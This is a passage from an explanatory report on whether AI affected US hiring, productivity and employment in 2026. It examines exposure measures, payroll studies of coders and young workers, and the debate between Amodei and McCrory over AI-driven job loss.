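The hiring rate can fall even when employers are not eliminating positions, because hires equal departures plus net job growth. The rate was about half a percentage point lower in October than in 2019, mostly because fewer people left their jobs and needed to be replaced. Fewer quits account for about 0.2 points of the decline, fewer layoffs for another 0.2, and slower job growth for the remaining 0.1 or so.

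But small changes in hiring can greatly affect job growth. In October, employers hired 5.4 million people and payrolls grew by 144,000. If employers had hired 3% fewer people and everything else had stayed the same, payrolls would have shrunk. AI could therefore have a large effect on job growth by changing the hiring rate by one or two tenths of a percentage point, which is barely visible in figures rounded to one decimal place.

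This market hurts people without a job most, because those who have lost a job or just finished school must compete for fewer starting positions. In November, 28% of unemployed people had been looking for 27 weeks or more. Lichtenberg quotes Laura Ullrich of the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, as saying the market feels stable to people with jobs and "anything but" to those looking for one. Having fewer openings also hurts people with jobs, since changing employers is a common way to get a raise. Average hourly pay rose 3.0% in the year to November, less than inflation.

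The economist Claudia Sahm warned early in the year that policymakers might overlook these people because they watch for layoffs and recessions. She told Pringle (2026), in *‘I just don’t have a good feeling about this’*, that worries about AI did not explain the low hiring rate. She suspected a slower structural change but did not identify it. Her comments date from January, so they do not cover the rest of 2026.

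Job openings are harder to reconcile with Amodei's warning. In the sequence Axios laid out in May 2025, companies first stop opening new positions. The openings rate instead rose from 4.0% in December 2025 to 4.6% in October 2026, its highest since May 2024. Employers had about 1.1 openings for every unemployed person that month. Irwin points out that finance and professional services, which seem vulnerable to AI, led October's increase. One month's increase is weak evidence, especially since openings in finance and insurance supposedly jumped by more than half. An opening also costs little to advertise, and total hires fell by 104,000 in October. Still, a general freeze on new positions should have pushed openings down over the year.

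### Growth and productivity

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) report *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The annual rate is how much the economy would grow in a year at that quarter's pace. Output rose by just over 1% in the quarter itself.

| Quarter of 2026 | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
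|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| April to June | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| July to September | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The first-quarter figure dates from June, and BEA's annual update in September may have changed it. Over the three quarters, the economy grew at an annual rate of about 2.9%, well below the bottom of Amodei's range. Third-quarter growth came close to 5%, but one fast quarter is not unusual. Growth was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and only 0.2% in the fourth (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

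Output would have to grow at an annual rate of nearly 12% in the last quarter of 2026 to finish 5% above its level in the last quarter of 2025. In late November, the Atlanta Fed, which updates its forecast as monthly data arrive, estimated the rate at 2.9%, according to *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026).

One figure in the third-quarter report does fall within 5 to 10%, the 5.8% growth rate of consumer spending and private fixed investment combined. But this rate measures growth in purchases, including imports such as foreign-made chips for an American data center. BEA subtracts imports when it calculates GDP because they are not US output.

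Productivity bears more directly on AI. BLS's main measure of labor productivity is output per hour worked at nonfarm businesses. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, while labor cost per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7%. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts productivity growth over the year to that quarter at 2.1%. BLS calculated both productivity figures before BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP. If the whole revision is to business output and hours worked stay the same, the one-year figure would rise to about 2.4%.

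Amodei's scenario would require much faster productivity growth than the US had in 2026. If unemployment rose from 4% to 10% by May 2030 and the labor force stayed the same size, the number of people with jobs would fall by about 1.8% a year. For output to grow by 5% a year, output per worker would then have to rise by about 7% a year, roughly three times the rate of productivity growth in 2026. For output to grow by 10% a year, it would have to rise by about 12% a year.

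### Whether AI explains growth without hiring

Output grew by about 2.2% in the year to the third quarter, several times as fast as payrolls. Rainey reported that Andrew Husby, an economist at the bank BNP Paribas, described this as a new normal in which job growth is slow and productivity growth "takes up more of the slack". AI fits that account well, because a company whose staff can do more with AI can serve more customers without hiring or laying off anyone. In the national figures, such companies would contribute to rising output per hour, falling labor costs per unit and little hiring.

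The timing fits less well, because productivity began to grow faster before many businesses used generative AI. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* reports growth of 2.7% a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. BLS put growth at 3.0% for 2024 and 2.2% for 2025 in its preliminary report for the fourth quarter of 2025, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*. If AI had become a major substitute for hiring in 2026, productivity growth should have sped up, but the one-year figure is no higher than in those years. AI may have prevented a sharper slowdown, but the national figures don't show this.

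Spending on AI also raises GDP, whether or not AI replaces any workers. When a company builds a data center, the construction and the American-made equipment count as output immediately, even if nobody ever uses the AI that runs there. Brown attributes the upward revision of third-quarter growth to the AI buildout, software investment and consumer spending. Data centers need few workers once they are running, so this kind of growth creates few permanent jobs. Part of the year's growth therefore came from companies' heavy spending on AI, whereas Amodei described growth that comes from AI doing the work itself.

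Weak labor supply is the best-supported explanation for slow job growth. Employers can't add 200,000 workers a month for long when the labor force is flat or shrinking. But weak labor supply cannot explain fast output growth. In *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans* (Gooding, 2026), Tara Watson of Brookings says that lower immigration reduces both GDP growth and job growth in the short run.

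Another problem for this explanation is that annual growth in hourly pay slowed from 3.9% in November 2025 to 3.0% a year later. If employers were competing for scarce workers, pay should have risen faster. The slowdown suggests employers' demand for labor was weak too, whether because of AI or something else.

The business cycle could account for some of the weak hiring. Companies often keep more staff than they need through a slowdown, then meet the next rise in orders with the people they already have. Productivity jumps for a quarter or two, and hiring follows later. The economy barely grew in the last quarter of 2025, which included a 43-day government shutdown, so a rebound in output without much hiring would not be surprising. If the business cycle is the cause, hiring should pick up in 2027 as long as demand stays strong, whereas if AI is the cause, output could keep growing while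 hiring stays low.

National productivity figures allow a rough estimate of how many jobs AI could have replaced. Productivity grew by about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. At 2.4%, growth in the latest year would be 0.9 percentage points faster. If AI caused the entire difference, and employers used all of it to avoid hiring instead of to produce more, AI would have replaced about 1.2 million of the country's roughly 135 million private-sector jobs. Both assumptions are extreme. Compared with the 2.7% pace that began in 2023, the latest year has no extra productivity growth to attribute to AI. Even 1.2 million jobs would be about an eighth of the 10 million additional unemployed people that a 10% unemployment rate implies.

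## White-collar employment and AI-exposed occupations

In 2026 employment fell in information and finance, two industries with many office workers, while total US employment grew slightly. The losses were too small to move the national unemployment rate much. Studies have found no clear difference in unemployment between occupations in which AI can do much of the work and those in which it can do little. The best evidence of an effect from AI is in programming. Two economists at the Federal Reserve Board estimate that the US would have about 500,000 more programming jobs if their growth had not slowed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

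### Three stand-ins for white-collar work

Industry, occupation and education, the usual stand-ins for white-collar work, each mislead in a different way.

Industry figures come from the employer survey, which is large and quick, but they count everyone on a company's payroll under that company's industry, whatever their job. An accountant at a hospital counts under health care, and a receptionist at a film studio counts under information. The category "professional and business services" covers law and consulting firms, as well as temp agencies, security companies and cleaning contractors.

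The information industry is a popular but poor proxy for technology companies because it includes newspapers, broadcasters and phone companies and leaves out many programmers. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) found that about a third of the people in programming-heavy occupations work in computer systems design, mostly as contractors. Official statistics put that industry under professional and business services. Software publishers, which are part of the information industry, employ only about 1% of the people in these occupations.

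Occupation comes closest to what people mean by white-collar work. The household survey records people's occupations, but its sample is small for any single one. Computer programmers were about 0.3% of workers in 2022, so a month's survey probably reaches fewer than 200 of them. Changes in job titles also affect the counts. If companies start calling their programmers "developers", the data will show fewer programmers and more developers even though their work hasn't changed.

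Education is the easiest proxy for white-collar work to track, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a monthly unemployment rate for people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree. That rate was just under 3% at the end of 2025. The group includes nurses and teachers but excludes office clerks without a degree, and the age limit removes most recent college graduates.

Even so, the graduate rate helps in judging the size of any effect. About 65 million graduates aged 25 and over are in the labor force, so a one-percentage-point rise in their unemployment rate would add roughly 650,000 unemployed people and raise the national rate by about 0.4 points. The national rate fell in 2026, so if graduate unemployment had risen that much, the number of unemployed people in the rest of the labor force would have had to fall by even more.

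### Information, finance and professional services

The table gives the number of payroll jobs in each industry. The information figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the July figures from Nevada Workforce's *US Economic Summary* (2026). They are not seasonally adjusted, so each change is between the same month in two different years.

| Industry | Jobs | Change over twelve months |
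|---|---|---|
| Information | 2.74 million (November 2026) | −105,000 (−3.7%) |
| Financial activities | 9.15 million (July 2026) | −129,000 (−1.4%) |
| Professional and business services | 22.65 million (July 2026) | Down during 2026, according to the payroll company ADP |

Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports ADP's statement about professional and business services, giving the direction of the change but not its size. The size matters because this industry is much larger than the others. A 1% decline would be about 226,000 jobs, slightly more than information and finance together lost in the year to July.

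Information is the industry where job losses sped up in 2026. It lost 35,000 jobs between January and December 2025 and another 108,000 in the next ten months, according to seasonally adjusted figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Nearly half of the later losses came in January and February. According to Crane and Soto, employment in the industry grew by 1.2% a year before the pandemic, and after ChatGPT's release it fell by an average of 2.8% a year, a slower decline than the one in 2026.

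This pattern is consistent with an effect of AI that grew as the models improved. But the industry had already been shrinking for three years, and the total combines software companies that need fewer programmers with broadcasters that are losing viewers.

The decline in finance began earlier. Employment in financial activities peaked in May 2025 and had fallen by 77,000 by March 2026, according to The Big Game Hunter's *Employment Situation Summary* (2026), which reprints the Bureau of Labor Statistics report for that month. The category includes real estate, but all of the March losses were in finance and insurance. By October, the Bureau reported little month-to-month change in employment in either information or financial activities.

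Information and finance together lost 223,000 jobs in the year to July. If each lost job had left one person unemployed, the losses would have added about 0.13 percentage points to the national unemployment rate. The actual effect was smaller because most people who leave a bank or a media company find other work or retire.

### How researchers measure AI exposure

Researchers looking for AI's effect on particular jobs first have to decide which jobs it could affect. They start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks people do in each of roughly 800 to 1,000 occupations. They score each task by how much AI could affect it, then average the scores for each occupation to measure its AI exposure.

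The most widely used AI exposure scores come from *GPTs Are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They asked human raters and GPT-4 whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score, known as β, is the share of its tasks that score 1 plus half the share that score 0.5.

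β describes what should be possible. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, added data on what people actually do with Claude. They call the result observed exposure. A task counts only if a language model could speed it up and Claude users do it often enough at work. It gets full weight if users hand the whole task to Claude and half weight if they work on it together with the model. The economists then weight tasks by the time workers spend on them.

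The simplified example of a programmer's job below shows how the two measures can differ. The tasks and time shares are invented, and both columns use the same time shares for easier comparison.

| Task | Share of time | Can a model halve the time? | Adds to β | How people use Claude | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | 50% | Yes, alone | 50 points | Hand over the task | 50 points |
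| Writing documentation | 20% | Yes, alone | 20 points | Work with Claude | 10 points |
| Testing on company systems | 20% | With added software | 10 points | Too rarely to count | 0 |
| Meeting clients | 10% | No | 0 | Not at all | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 80% | | 60% |

Computer programmers have an observed exposure of 75%, the highest of any occupation. Customer service representatives come second, and data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. Actual use often falls far short of possible use. For computer and mathematical occupations, β is 94%, but observed exposure was only 33% in March 2026. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorizing drug refills, which counts as fully exposed under β, though they had never seen anyone use Claude for it. Laws, software requirements and the need for human review can all limit the use of AI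 for tasks it could do.

### Why a high score does not predict job loss

Suppose AI halves the time for every task in the table that a model can speed up, alone or with added software. The programmer then needs 55% of the original time to produce the same software. For the same exposure, the employer needs about 17% fewer programmers if customers want 50% more software as a result, but 10% more programmers if they want twice as much.

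TPRI (2026), a Boston University research group, argues that software has long followed the second path. Better tools made software cheaper and new products possible, and demand grew enough to employ more developers even though each program took less work. This pattern may continue, but the past is weaker evidence if AI improves faster than companies can find new uses for software.

Bank tellers are a less clear example. Cash machines took over much of their work, yet the number of tellers stayed roughly flat after 1980, partly because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them. Crane and Soto calculate that teller employment would have grown sharply if tellers had kept their share of the banking workforce. The machines reduced the need for tellers within banks, but the growth of banking offset the effect on total teller employment.

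Earlier attempts to identify vulnerable jobs are also a reason for caution. A prominent study classed about a quarter of US jobs as easy to move abroad, but a decade later employment in most of them had grown at a healthy rate.

For every 10-percentage-point increase in an occupation's observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of its employment growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. Even for programmers, whose observed exposure is 75%, the difference from an unexposed occupation is only about 4.5 points over the decade. β alone does not correlate with the projections.

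Researchers also don't fully agree on which jobs are exposed. Crane and Soto compared the most exposed occupations under β with those under an early version of Anthropic's usage data, with each group covering about a fifth of employment. Only about half of the workers in one group were also in the other. β relies on ratings by GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and so contained little information about what later models could do. The usage data covered only one company's chatbot and left out business customers. Both measures put nearly all programmers in the top group, so findings about programmers depend less on the choice of measure than findings about office workers in general.

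### Unemployment among exposed workers

The household survey asks unemployed people about their last job, so researchers can assign them exposure scores too. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30% with none. They used difference-in-differences, which measures how the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates changes. If unemployment rose from 2.5% to 3% among exposed workers and from 5% to 5.4% among the others, the estimated effect would be 0.1 percentage points, because the other 0.4 points of the increase were common to both groups.

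Researchers found that the gap in unemployment between workers in AI-exposed occupations and other workers had changed very little since ChatGPT's release. Unemployment among exposed workers had risen slightly relative to the others, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The study could detect a relative increase of about one percentage point, by its own estimate. A quarter of the labor force is about 43 million people, so some 400,000 could have become unemployed because of AI without a clear result. This makes the study only slightly more sensitive than the national unemployment rate, in which an increase of nearly half a million people over a year could be due to chance. But comparing the two groups removes the effect of anything that affects both equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring.

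The two economists describe a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" in which unemployment in the exposed group would double from 3% to 6%. An increase of that size should be visible in the data. It would put about 1.3 million more people out of work but raise the national rate by only about three quarters of a percentage point.

The comparison can also miss some effects of AI. If AI hurt the whole economy, for instance because displaced professionals spent less in restaurants, unemployment could rise equally in both groups, leaving the gap unchanged. The groups were also very different before ChatGPT's release. The exposed workers earned 47% more on average and were nearly four times as likely to have graduate degrees. A recession that hit construction and restaurants hardest could hide an effect of AI on office workers. During the pandemic, for example, unemployment rose more among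 the less exposed.

Other studies of workers of all ages mostly agree. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), as described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations, with broadly the same result across several measures of exposure. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which uses payroll records, reports that employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed.

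AI could lower wages without reducing employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the occupations that use Claude most. It estimated the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The effect was strongest among the lowest-paid quarter of workers and not significant among top earners. This pattern is hard to reconcile with AI replacing lawyers and consultants, though it could fit customer service and clerical work.

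### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale University, looks at the whole economy. Its researchers reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people in the most vulnerable occupations would shrink. Their first study, summarized in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, measured how the occupational mix changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a broadly stable labor market.

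For example, if clerks fall from 10% to 8% of all workers, two workers in every hundred would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. Researchers can compare the speed of this shift with that of shifts in earlier periods, such as the spread of the internet.

The Budget Lab's update of 14 October 2026 also found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Nor did changes in the occupational mix clearly follow AI's arrival. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that another 2026 Yale study, by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn, found no effect on total employment after adjusting for existing differences between exposed and unexposed occupations.

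These results are good evidence against a large, general displacement of office workers by October, but much weaker evidence about single occupations. If 500,000 programming jobs were missing, the occupational mix of a country with about 160 million jobs would differ by only about 0.3 percentage points, which would be easy to overlook. The mix would not change at all if employers cut exposed and unexposed jobs at the same rate.

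### Coders

An effect should appear first in programming, because programming is among the most common uses of AI at work. Crane and Soto classed workers as "coders" if O*NET rates programming as an important skill for their occupation. The group includes software developers, computer programmers, database administrators and some scientists. It made up about 3.7% of US employment in 2022, or 5.8 million jobs.

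Even this definition required judgment. O*NET's task list for software developers includes designing software and meeting clients but little coding. The two economists included developers anyway because people with that title describe their work as hands-on programming.

Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before November 2022 and by only about 1% a year afterwards. Many things changed in the technology industry in 2022, however. Interest rates rose, online spending fell back after the pandemic, and companies that had hired heavily began to reconsider. To separate these from a change specific to coders, Crane and Soto estimated how fast coder employment would have grown if it had simply followed the industries that employ coders:

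predicted coder growth = the sum, over all industries, of (share of coders in the industry × growth of its other employment)

If half of all coders worked in an industry growing by 4% and half in one that wasn't growing, the predicted growth in coder employment would be 2%. If coder employment then fell by 1%, the three-point gap would be specific to coders. The method assumes that, without a change in technology or something similar, an industry keeps the same mix of occupations as it grows or shrinks.

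After ChatGPT's release, the growth of coder employment relative to this prediction slowed by about 3.2 percentage points a year. As a check, the economists ran the same test on the fifth of jobs least exposed to AI and found no significant slowdown in the full sample. The figure of 500,000 comes from starting with 5.8 million jobs and lowering annual growth by 3 percentage points for three years, which leaves about 5.3 million.

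This shortfall is the gap between actual employment and what it would have been had it grown at the same rate as a comparison group's, not a count of layoffs. Coder employment continued to rise. James Bessen of Boston University found that the number of software developers had reached a record 2.5 million after three years of AI use, according to a report excerpted on Slashdot. This is consistent with the shortfall, since employment in an occupation can reach a record while growing much more slowly than before.

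Crane and Soto caution that their estimate is not a count of jobs AI has destroyed. Many people who would have become coders presumably work in other occupations, where they may use AI to write code. Crane and Soto do not expect these 500,000 people to be unemployed. If all of them were, the national unemployment rate would be only about 0.3 percentage points higher.

The timing also raises doubts about the cause. The gap widened significantly only in mid-2024, which makes sense if managers waited to see whether the tools worked. But a statistical test for the date of the break picked June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The paper suggests that the test may have detected the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI.

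Another possible cause of the slowdown is a change in tax law. From 2022, companies had to deduct research costs, including many developers' salaries, over several years, which made developers more expensive in the short run. But the slowdown also appears in industries that employ few coders, where the tax change should matter less, so taxes probably do not explain all of it. The result is more sensitive to how coders are defined. When the economists made the group about a quarter smaller or larger, most estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

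Their study is still the strongest evidence of an AI effect among workers of all ages, because it tests a specific prediction in the most exposed kind of work and accounts for the slump in technology. The evidence fits a slowdown in hiring better than a collapse, because a sudden glut of unemployed programmers should have pushed coders' wages down, and those wages show no break in 2022. Employers may also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, in which case the slowdown would have come before any gain in productivity.

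### McCrory's forecast and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, McCrory argued in an essay on X that AI had not materially raised US unemployment. He forecast that the rate would not rise noticeably over the following year, "at least not because of AI", Lichtenberg reported.

McCrory's case rests partly on labor market data. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job was near its highest in decades. He had also used newer data to repeat the comparison of exposed and unexposed workers, and again found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers. He added that workers were not switching occupations faster than before, according to a summary in Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026).

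McCrory called AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged", meaning that a model can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. He estimated that AI's quality-adjusted output had grown by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. Yet Claude did not regularly handle all the tasks of any occupation listed in O*NET. People with more expertise in a subject succeeded with Claude more often and recovered better when it made a mistake. After six months of use, people were more likely to treat it as a "thought partner". McCrory reasoned that experience and expertise would not help so much if the AI were good enough on its own.

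The labor market data are the more convincing evidence. As the programmer example shows, an employer can cut jobs long before AI handles every task in them, so the lack of a fully automated occupation does little to rule out job losses. The evidence on experienced users may also partly reflect who they are, because people who find Claude unhelpful are less likely to still be using it six months later. That evidence also describes the models of early 2026, while Amodei's forecast depends on how good later models become.

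Amodei thinks AI will become a "general labor substitute for humans" and is spreading faster than earlier technologies. Lichtenberg points out that this speed weakens the case that rising demand will keep people employed, because markets and workers need time to adjust.

McCrory does not rule out a much larger disruption. He conceded that if AI began to automate research itself, standard economic models allow for explosive growth. He thinks essential tasks that resist automation could slow this down, both in research and in writing software. He and Amodei disagree about whether such tasks will remain, and for how long. Amodei expects developers to keep finding and removing AI's weaknesses, which McCrory's argument relies on.

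Both men could be right, because their forecasts cover different periods. McCrory's runs to July 2027 and Amodei's to May 2030. The data so far favor McCrory, since unemployment fell from 4.2% in June to 4.0% in November, but only four months of his year had passed. His forecast is also harder to disprove because it includes the words "because of AI". If unemployment rose in a recession, he could attribute the increase to a cause other than AI, and the national rate alone would not show whether he was right.

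Anthropic has a commercial interest in both messages. Evidence that AI helps workers makes Claude easier to sell and gives lawmakers less reason to restrict it. A warning that AI may replace most office workers implies that the company's product is very powerful. Anthropic's policy paper supports Amodei's view of the long-term risk, stating that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor".

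McCrory contradicted his chief executive in public, which makes him somewhat more credible. More importantly, other people can check the main result, because the unemployment figures come from a public survey. Researchers at Yale, who don't sell an AI model, reached a similar conclusion. The claims about how people work with Claude are harder to check, since outsiders see only the anonymized data that Anthropic chooses to publish.

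### How many businesses use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ widely. Roughly 18% of US businesses reported using it in the Census Bureau's regular survey around the end of 2025. Yotzov and colleagues, who surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, reported in early 2026 that about 70% of firms used it.

Much of the difference comes from how the surveys weight firms and which AI applications they ask about. The Census Bureau gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a corporation with 30,000, and most US businesses are tiny, so a low share of firms can use AI even when a high share of workers have employers that do. The executive survey asks about a wide range of applications, from text generation to robotics.

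Individuals have often adopted AI before their employers. More than half of working-age Americans had used generative AI by August 2025, according to a survey cited in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), though that figure can include people who have only tried a chatbot. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that use at work has generally risen, but that some recent surveys show a decline. It also finds that adoption is higher among US firms than among firms in the other three countries it studied.

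AI's effect on jobs depends more on how firms use it than on whether they have it. An employee who uses a chatbot to polish emails saves a few minutes, while a company that rebuilds its customer service around AI may need fewer people. *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring*, a New York Fed article (Athreya, 2026), concluded in August that the evidence on adoption pointed to muted effects on labor and hiring so far.

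The executives in the four-country survey gave similar answers. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had affected neither their employment nor their productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by an average of 0.7% over the next three years. A 0.7% reduction in the roughly 135 million private-sector jobs in the United States would be about 950,000 jobs, less than a tenth of the additional unemployment in Amodei's scenario. Executives know their own hiring plans, but they answered before the stronger models of 2026 came out.

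## Employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations

Payroll records suggest that in June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Studies of workers of all ages have found little effect of AI on jobs, but young workers are a small part of the workforce, so even a sharp drop among them would barely change those averages.

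These figures come from the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which tracks employment since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The three Stanford economists treat the gap as an early warning sign but do not claim that AI caused it, partly because it shrinks when they account for education and some of the divergence began before 2022.

### The payroll records

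ADP is the largest payroll company in the United States, and its clients employ more than 26 million people. The economists use records from firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The set of firms is fixed so that adding a new ADP client doesn't appear as a jump in hiring.

No monthly government survey can reliably track young workers' employment by occupation. The employer survey does not record workers' ages or occupations, and the household survey is too small. In a typical month it reaches only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, and its employment estimates for groups this small often jump by 20% or more from one month to the next.

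ADP matches more than 7,000 standardized job titles to occupations, which the economists rank by their β scores and divide into exposure quintiles. The least exposed quintile includes freight movers, cleaners and plumbers. Cooks and nursing assistants are in the second quintile, and registered nurses and truck drivers are in the third. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed quintile. The quintiles differ in number of workers. In a similar ADP sample, the most exposed fifth of occupations accounts for 38% of employment and the least exposed fifth for 6%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

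About 30% of the payroll records lack a job title. The economists fill the gaps with the worker's most recent title or, if there is none, the next one. They say this choice does not drive their findings. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile fell either way, but by 12% with the gaps filled and by 8% without.

Outsiders can't check the individual records, which belong to ADP, but the Stanford lab publishes results for each occupation. ADP also helps fund the lab.

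### How the 19% figure works

From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most AI-exposed quintiles of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been had it also grown by 10% (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Only 110 of those 210 jobs ever existed, and the other 100 are growth that exposed occupations missed. The 19% shortfall therefore does not mean that a fifth of these workers lost their jobs. The calculation also assumes that exposed occupations would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the others, which is a strong assumption because the comparison group is largely cooks, nurses and truck drivers.

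Total employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 1.9%, much less than the 19%. About 57% of them worked in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations in November 2022, so an 11% decline there lowered the age group's total employment by about 6%, but growth in other occupations made up for most of this. Employment grew in every older age group over the same period, by as much as 11% among those aged 35 to 40.

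### The 13% and 16% figures in earlier versions

Earlier versions of the study reported a decline of 13%, using data to July 2025, and then 16%, using data to September 2025. These figures are not directly comparable with the new 19% because they come from a different calculation. By the measure that now gives 19%, the shortfall in July 2025 was already 15%.

The older figures come from a regression that compares occupations within the same firm. If a software company cut its young staff by 10% in every occupation while a hospital expanded its young staff by 10% in every occupation, a simple count would show exposed employment falling relative to other employment, because most of the software company's jobs are exposed and most of the hospital's are not. The regression would attribute the whole difference to the two firms and show no effect of exposure. It would show an effect only if exposed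 jobs did worse than other jobs at the same firm.

This method helps keep a bad year for software companies from looking like an effect of AI. But it can also hide a real effect if AI leads a company to hire fewer people of every kind. The newer measure needs no such modeling, but it also picks up anything else that hurts employers of exposed workers more than other employers.

The regression results have become less stable. In the first version, the estimated decline for the most exposed quintile was 11.7 log points (one log point is roughly one percent). The economists have since improved how they match job titles to occupations and begun filling in missing titles. Applying the original rules for selecting firms to the current data gives a decline of 5.3 log points, which is not statistically significant. For the second most exposed quintile, the estimated decline grew from 10.5 to 12.8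 log points. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), which summarizes the revision, acknowledges that this sensitivity raises "legitimate questions" about AI's role and about how far the results apply outside the sample.

On the simple measure, the gap widened by about four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026, or a little over a third of a point a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*, described the effect as growing by roughly half a percentage point a month, which matches the average pace from November 2022 to July 2025. The gap is still growing, with no sign of acceleration. Erik Brynjolfsson told Lichtenberg that the effect, whatever it is, is not going away.

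### Workers of other ages

Across all ages, the ADP records show no widespread job loss. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. This agrees with the studies that found no general displacement of office workers.

The table compares employment growth in the most and least exposed quintiles for each age group, using the smaller set of firms with records since January 2018.

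| Age | Growth in the most exposed quintile minus growth in the least exposed |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 points |
| 26–30 | −4.8 points |
| 31–34 | −1.4 points |
| 35–40 | +0.1 points |
| 41–49 | +3.1 points |
| 50 and over | −0.9 points |

Only the difference for the youngest group is statistically significant, which makes some explanations less likely. If customers had stopped buying software, for example, employers would presumably have needed fewer experienced programmers too.

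Lower employment among the youngest workers may spread to older groups as those workers age. Someone who was 24 in November 2022 was 27 or 28 in June 2026. If employers hired fewer beginners in 2023, fewer people had three years of experience in 2026, which would reduce employment in the next age group even if employers valued experienced workers as much as before. Lichtenberg reported that employment of workers aged 31 to 34 fell by 1.7% in the year to April 2026, while employment of those aged 35 to 40 grew by 2%. The decline could be an early sign that AI is affecting more experienced workers, but one year's figures aren't enough to distinguish this from the effect of aging.

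### Fewer hires

Employment can fall because more people leave or because fewer join. The economists count a hire when a worker appears on a firm's payroll after being absent the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from it. They total hires and separations separately over 12 months and divide each total by the number of workers a year earlier.

The separation rate fell after 2022 in both exposed and less exposed occupations. For young workers, the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Hiring rates also fell, and a gap in hiring opened between the two groups. Suppose a company with 100 young programmers used to lose 30 a year and hire 30. If it now loses 25 and hires 20, it ends the year with 95, even though fewer people left.

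This matches the first stage of the sequence Axios described in May 2025.

The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* describes a similar pattern. It attributes the decline mainly to fewer people entering exposed occupations directly from outside the labor force, as students do when they go from university to an office job. Layoffs and unemployed workers' difficulty finding jobs contributed little. The paper concludes that the effect on the national unemployment rate has been slight.

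### Where AI does the whole task

If AI is causing the decline, the decline should be largest in occupations where people hand over whole tasks to AI. The economists tested this with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. A conversation counts as automation when the user delegates a task, and as complementary use when the user works through a task with Claude or asks it to explain something.

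For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard-deviation increase in occupations' automation. The difference shrank to 3.6 points at ages 26 to 30 and almost disappeared among workers over 50. Complementary use had no clear association with young workers' employment and a small positive one for workers over 40. Newer Claude data gave similar results.

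The economists regard this as their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs. It is more specific than a general decline in exposed occupations, and a slump in office hiring would not obviously cause it. But the data come from users of one company's model, who may not work in the occupation they ask about. For example, a conversation about accounting may come from a shop owner who has never employed an accountant.

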